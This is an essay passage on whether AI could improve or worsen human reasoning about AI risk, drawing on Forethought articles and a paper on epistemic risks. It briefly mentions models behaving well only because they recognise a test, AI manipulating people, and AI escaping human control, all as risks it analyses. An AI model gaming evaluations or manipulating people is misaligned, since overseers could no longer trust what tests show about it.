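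Early study has a similar weakness. If models behave well because they recognise a test, researchers may become confident for bad reasons, which lowers b. Having few developers should also make it easier to act, which would raise a and make good reasoning more valuable. If a were 0.8 and b and b* were the same as in the pandemic, perfect reasoning would be worth 0.12, twice as much as in the pandemic.

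### Could AI improve the reasoning?

Unlike a virus in a pandemic, AI may help people understand the risks it poses. Forethought suggests using it to write and score many forecasting questions, and to learn which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. Researchers could also train a model only on old documents and test its forecasts against later events. *AI for epistemics*, a later Forethought article, argues that better tools for reasoning could radically improve the prospects of a safe transition to advanced AI. Decision-makers who used them well would have a higher b, and human failures of reasoning would matter less.

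The tools could arrive quickly. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects automated research to shorten the time needed to build them. But automated research would also speed up everything else, and a forecasting tool that arrives after a dangerous capability can't help people recognise that capability in time. Forethought therefore thinks the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a great deal.

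AI could also make collective reasoning worse. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, describe three ways: AI can manipulate people, people can lose skills by letting it think for them, and feedback between people and AI systems can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. They believe AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how societies form beliefs, but that this will not happen by default. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* expresses the hope that AI advisers will warn leaders away from a dangerous course, but notes that AI companies have an incentive to train their models not to voice concerns about AI development.

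AI advisers may also struggle with the same lack of feedback as people. Forethought notes that building technology usually gives quicker and clearer results than forecasting or policy work. A developer can train a model on thousands of programming problems and check every answer, but can't do the same for the question of whether a new AI system will escape human control. AI advice may therefore improve most slowly on that question, where a higher b would help most.
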